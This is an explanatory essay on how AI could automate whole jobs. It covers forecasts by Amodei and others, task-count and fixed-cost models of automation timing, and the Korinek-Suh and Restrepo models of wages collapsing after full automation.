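Both studies can be right, because one follows established freelancers in lines of work exposed to AI and the other compares AI-related projects with the rest. A translator can lose clients while a programmer gets a large contract to build a translation tool. The comparison of budgets can't show that AI made any project bigger, since clients may want AI in projects that were already ambitious. OpenAI also found that clients were combining tasks in new ways, so some of what they used to buy separately may now be part of a larger project.

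In 2026 Upwork lowered its revenue forecast for the year from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. Management said the new forecast assumed faster automation by AI and no improvement in the labor market. But changes to Google's search engine were also sending Upwork fewer new clients, which would have reduced its revenue even if AI had not automated any freelance tasks.

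## What could make whole-job automation come quickly?

Whole jobs could disappear quickly if AI models learn the last human tasks in them soon after learning the rest. Many partly automated jobs still exist because of those last tasks, so a job could look safe for years and then disappear within months. People who expect this often accept that these bottlenecks protect workers, but doubt the protection will last long.

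### Who expects fast replacement?

Dario Amodei has made the best-known forecast. In May 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). In June 2026, in the Bloomberg interview *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he repeated the jobs forecast with the same one-to-five-year range, which moved its latest date from 2030 to 2031.

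Between those two interviews, Amodei made his more hopeful remark about everyone doing the last 10 percent of a job. But he immediately added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. Cheaper legal work may eventually attract enough new clients to keep every lawyer busy, but that doesn't help a lawyer who loses a job years before then.

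Tawil sorts the people in this debate into three camps.

| Camp | Prominent members | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| The alarmed | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek | AI replaces much of white-collar labor over roughly a decade |
| The patient | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu | AI spreads through the economy over several decades |
| The excited | Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, David Autor | AI creates more work for people than it removes (for Autor, only a possibility) |

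Part of the patient camp's case has already weakened. In April 2026, Tawil cited a best score of 4.17 percent on the Remote Labor Index as evidence that models couldn't handle complex projects, but by November the best score was 41.3 percent. The camp's arguments about unreliable models and slow-moving organizations don't depend on that score.

Anthropic has also published scenarios for the US economy. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that annual output by January 2030 reaches $33.6 trillion without AI, $34.1 trillion with a modest effect, $36.3 trillion with a substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme case, which implies growth of more than 9 percent a year. The headline figure in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs in four years* (Jassem, 2026) comes from the same scenarios. The scenarios describe what would follow from different rates of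 progress and are not predictions that those job losses will happen.

### What happens when the last task goes?

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, pay can rise while machines take over most of a job, because the worker's remaining tasks become more valuable. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what happens when machines can do the remaining tasks too. In that model, workers earn a premium as long as only they can do something essential. Once machines can do it, workers have no other task to move to, and their pay falls to the cost of having a computer do the work.

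Suppose a lawyer earns $200 an hour because only lawyers can negotiate settlements. If a model learns to negotiate equally well for $15 an hour, clients have no reason to pay a lawyer more than $15. A lawyer who won't work for that loses the job, even if lawyers' pay was rising the year before.

How suddenly automation happens depends on what was holding it back. If computing is cheap but developers don't yet know how to automate the task, firms switch as soon as someone works it out. If developers know how but computing is expensive, firms wait for the price to fall, and pay adjusts gradually.

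Much office work looks closer to the sudden case, since running GPT-5 on a GDPval task cost well under 1 percent of the expert's cost. But Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, that many other tasks would still cost far more with AI than with people. They expect the real transition to mix both cases.

Jobs may also decline more slowly because models rarely learn a task all at once. A model that negotiates well 60 percent of the time can take the easy cases and leave the rest to lawyers. Even after the model improves, the law may require a person to sign the settlement. That requirement wouldn't protect many jobs, though, if one lawyer could sign for hundreds of cases.

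### Two tasks or twenty?

The number of tasks in a job makes a large difference to when AI can do all of them. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance each year of learning any task it can't yet do, and learning one task doesn't help with another. The chance that it can do every task in a job with *n* tasks after *t* years is:

(1 − 0.8ᵗ)ⁿ

The first row of this table shows how long it takes for that chance to reach 50 percent. The other rows change the assumptions.

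| Rate of progress | Two-task job | Twenty-task job |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year, each task separately | 5.5 years | 15.1 years |
| 40% a year, each task separately | 2.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 20% a year, all tasks at once | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |

In the first row, the same rate of progress gives dates almost ten years apart. Most of the twenty-task jobs become fully automatable only in the second decade. After ten years, AI can do 89 percent of their tasks, but it can do every task in only 10 percent of the jobs. After twenty years, it can do every task in 79 percent of them.

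Faster progress narrows the gap between the two jobs to about four years. If a single advance lets AI do everything, having many tasks gives no protection at all. The truth is probably somewhere between the first row and the last, because models' abilities tend to improve together but remain uneven. (These are dates by which AI could do the job, and firms would take longer to act on it.)

### Why jobs with few tasks may go first

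Employers' incentives make the gap between the two jobs wider still, because of the fixed cost of automating a task that Imas describes.

Suppose a firm pays 100 workers a total of $10 million a year, and automating each task costs $10 million. If the job has two tasks, the firm can automate both for $20 million and recover the money in two years. If the job has 20 tasks, automating them all costs $200 million, which takes 20 years to recover.

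That protection can disappear when only one task is left to automate. If cheap software from other companies can already do 19 of the 20 tasks, the firm has to spend only $10 million to automate the last one. It recovers that in a year if it still employs all 100 workers. A reader commenting on Imas's post concluded that workers in such jobs will become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

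Imas is concerned about warehouse workers as well as truck drivers. Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run autonomous trucks on limited routes, and some firms abroad operate "dark warehouses" around the clock with very few people.

But a strong incentive doesn't make a task easy to automate. Replacing drivers has always been worth a lot of money, yet Tawil notes that reliable self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Few job descriptions list only one or two tasks. A truck driver may also have to deal with a burst tire or a closed road, and a company can't remove the driver until it has another way to handle such problems.

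### What a general model adds

Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in a January 2026 essay. If he is right, a firm won't need a separate investment for each task. Suppose a general system in the example above costs $30 million to install and can do everything in either job. It pays for itself in three years whether the job has two tasks or 20.

A general model can also save the time people spend passing work back and forth. If a machine does every second task in a sequence of 20, there are 19 hand-offs between it and the worker, which take more than three hours at ten minutes each. A model that does the whole sequence needs only instructions at the start and a check at the end, so a firm might use it even for a few tasks that the worker does better.

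Uneven ability therefore matters much more for replacing a whole job than for automating parts of it. A model that is fairly good at every task in a job may be a better replacement than one that is excellent at a few.

One problem with removing the hand-offs is that people learn from them. Tawil gives the example of a financial manager who could have AI build a financial model but may still want an analyst to explain its assumptions and question the investment. The writer Dwarkesh Patel argues that current AI models don't keep learning from feedback as a worker does, so they struggle to pick up the unwritten knowledge that many jobs need. Better memory would weaken Patel's objection, but someone would still need to check a long piece of work that nobody saw in progress.

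### Firms that never had the job

A new firm can do without some of the tasks in an old job. For example, a conventional warehouse needs somebody to walk the aisles and collect goods, but one designed for machines can bring the shelves to a robot, so nobody has to build a machine that walks like a person.

Removing tasks from a job at random doesn't bring full automation much closer. If a redesign removes ten of the 20 tasks this way, the time until there is a 50 percent chance of full automation falls only from 15.1 years to 12.1. Removing the hardest tasks helps much more. For example, a shop that sells everything at a fixed price doesn't need anyone who can haggle.

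Some evidence suggests that young firms benefit a lot from learning to use AI. Tawil cites an experiment by researchers at INSEAD and Harvard Business School in which randomly chosen start-ups received training on uses of AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. This result doesn't show whether the trained start-ups took customers from older firms or how many people they hired.

The excited camp expects such firms to create jobs. Tawil also cites a study of Finnish manufacturers that adopted automation technologies between 1994 and 2018 and increased employment by 23 percent, partly by making new products. Job losses at competitors may have offset some of that growth. The machines, such as welding robots and laser cutters, were also far less general than today's AI.

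### Where would displaced workers go?

In the past, people who lost work in one profession could often move to a similar one. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarizes Amodei's argument that this may not work again, because AI affects finance, consulting, law and management at the same time and could also do many of the new office jobs that would normally appear. AI is also improving within each field, so the people who lose their jobs might be those below a certain level of ability in every profession.

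*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why new jobs might not help. It divides work into pieces much smaller than O*NET's tasks. At that level, a new occupation such as prompt engineering is a new combination of old activities, including deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. An AI that could do all of these pieces could also do jobs nobody has invented yet.

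The evidence so far favors the optimists. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects AI to change every job and create many new ones, according to Fortune (2026). Software engineering is a good early test because models are especially strong at it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported in May that software engineering openings on Indeed rose by more than 18 percent in a year, while openings overall fell by 4.3 percent. This is good evidence that demand for programmers hadn't collapsed, but weaker evidence about the future, because demand can also rise just before AI becomes able to do a job's last remaining tasks.

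People may also keep jobs where customers want a human. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since human struggle and achievement are a large part of what spectators pay for. Tawil adds that if AI makes people richer, they may spend more on therapists, trainers, restaurants and handmade goods. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything, if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

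Amodei doubts that there would be enough of this work. In passages quoted in CXM World's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Discusses Customer Service Among AI Risks*, he wrote that many people find AI more patient than a therapist, and that his sister preferred Claude's bedside manner to her care providers' during a difficult pregnancy. One patient's experience is weak evidence of what most people want. But he is right that the number of such jobs matters, since there would have to be enough for nearly everyone who needs work.

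### What happens to wages when machines can do everything?

Korinek and Suh's model shows how wages could rise for a long time and then collapse. It assumes that the economy needs many kinds of tasks, and that doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity. In the simplest version, a unit of capital, such as machines and computers, does an automated task as well as a unit of labor, and the supply of both is fixed.

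Labor stops being scarce when:

share of tasks machines can do = capital ÷ (capital + labor)

With ten units of capital for each unit of labor, that happens at 10 ÷ 11, or 91 percent. People still have some tasks to themselves at that point, but there aren't enough of them to keep everyone busy. Some people have to compete with machines, so a unit of labor earns no more than a unit of capital. The model gives these wages when tasks are very hard to substitute for each other (an elasticity of 0.2):

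| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage (1 = no automation) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 82% | 6.8 |
| 85% | 6.0 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

Wages rise almost sevenfold and then fall by about 85 percent, even though total output never falls. Workers who looked only at their pay would have little warning of the drop.

Investment can delay the fall in wages. With 100 units of capital per unit of labor, workers stay scarce until machines can do 99 percent of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. If AI quickly automates office work but many harder tasks remain, wages can collapse and later recover as capital accumulates. If enough tasks always remain that machines can't do, wages can rise forever.

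In Korinek and Suh's two scenarios with full automation, machines can do everything within five years in one and 20 in the other, and wages collapse in both. They took these timelines as assumptions from an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023.

Restrepo asks where wages end up if AI can do every task with a finite amount of computing and the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. In his model, machines eventually do all the work that economic growth depends on, and a worker who competes with them earns:

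wage = price of computing × computing needed to replace the worker

If it takes $20 of computing to do an hour of an accountant's most demanding work, the accountant earns $20 an hour no matter how rich the economy becomes. People may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or crafts, but that work pays less than it would cost to automate, because otherwise firms would automate it. Growth comes from adding computers, so labor's share of national income falls toward zero.

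That limit could be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. On those figures, 8 billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. But labor's share could fall much sooner if AI can do people's work with far less computing than a brain uses.

Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn more than they did before automation, because some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Thompson and colleagues reply that today's workers start from partial automation. In the table, going from no automation to 91 percent leaves wages where they began, but going from 82 to 91 percent cuts them by about 85 percent. Restrepo accepts that his argument can also fail if the zone has to compete with AI firms for scarce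 resources such as land and energy.

Both papers' results for full automation depend on AI being able to do every task. If people insist on human nurses or judges and the economy can't do without their work, their wages could keep rising. Restrepo's results also need computing to keep growing, which Thompson and colleagues question. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, though. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements in language models from 2014 to 2023 were worth a 22,000-fold increase in computing.

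Matthew Barnett, a startup cofounder whom Tawil places at the extreme end of the alarmed camp, guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years. In Restrepo's model, that could happen only if the computing that replaces a worker, plus any energy and machinery it uses, cost less than feeding and housing a person.
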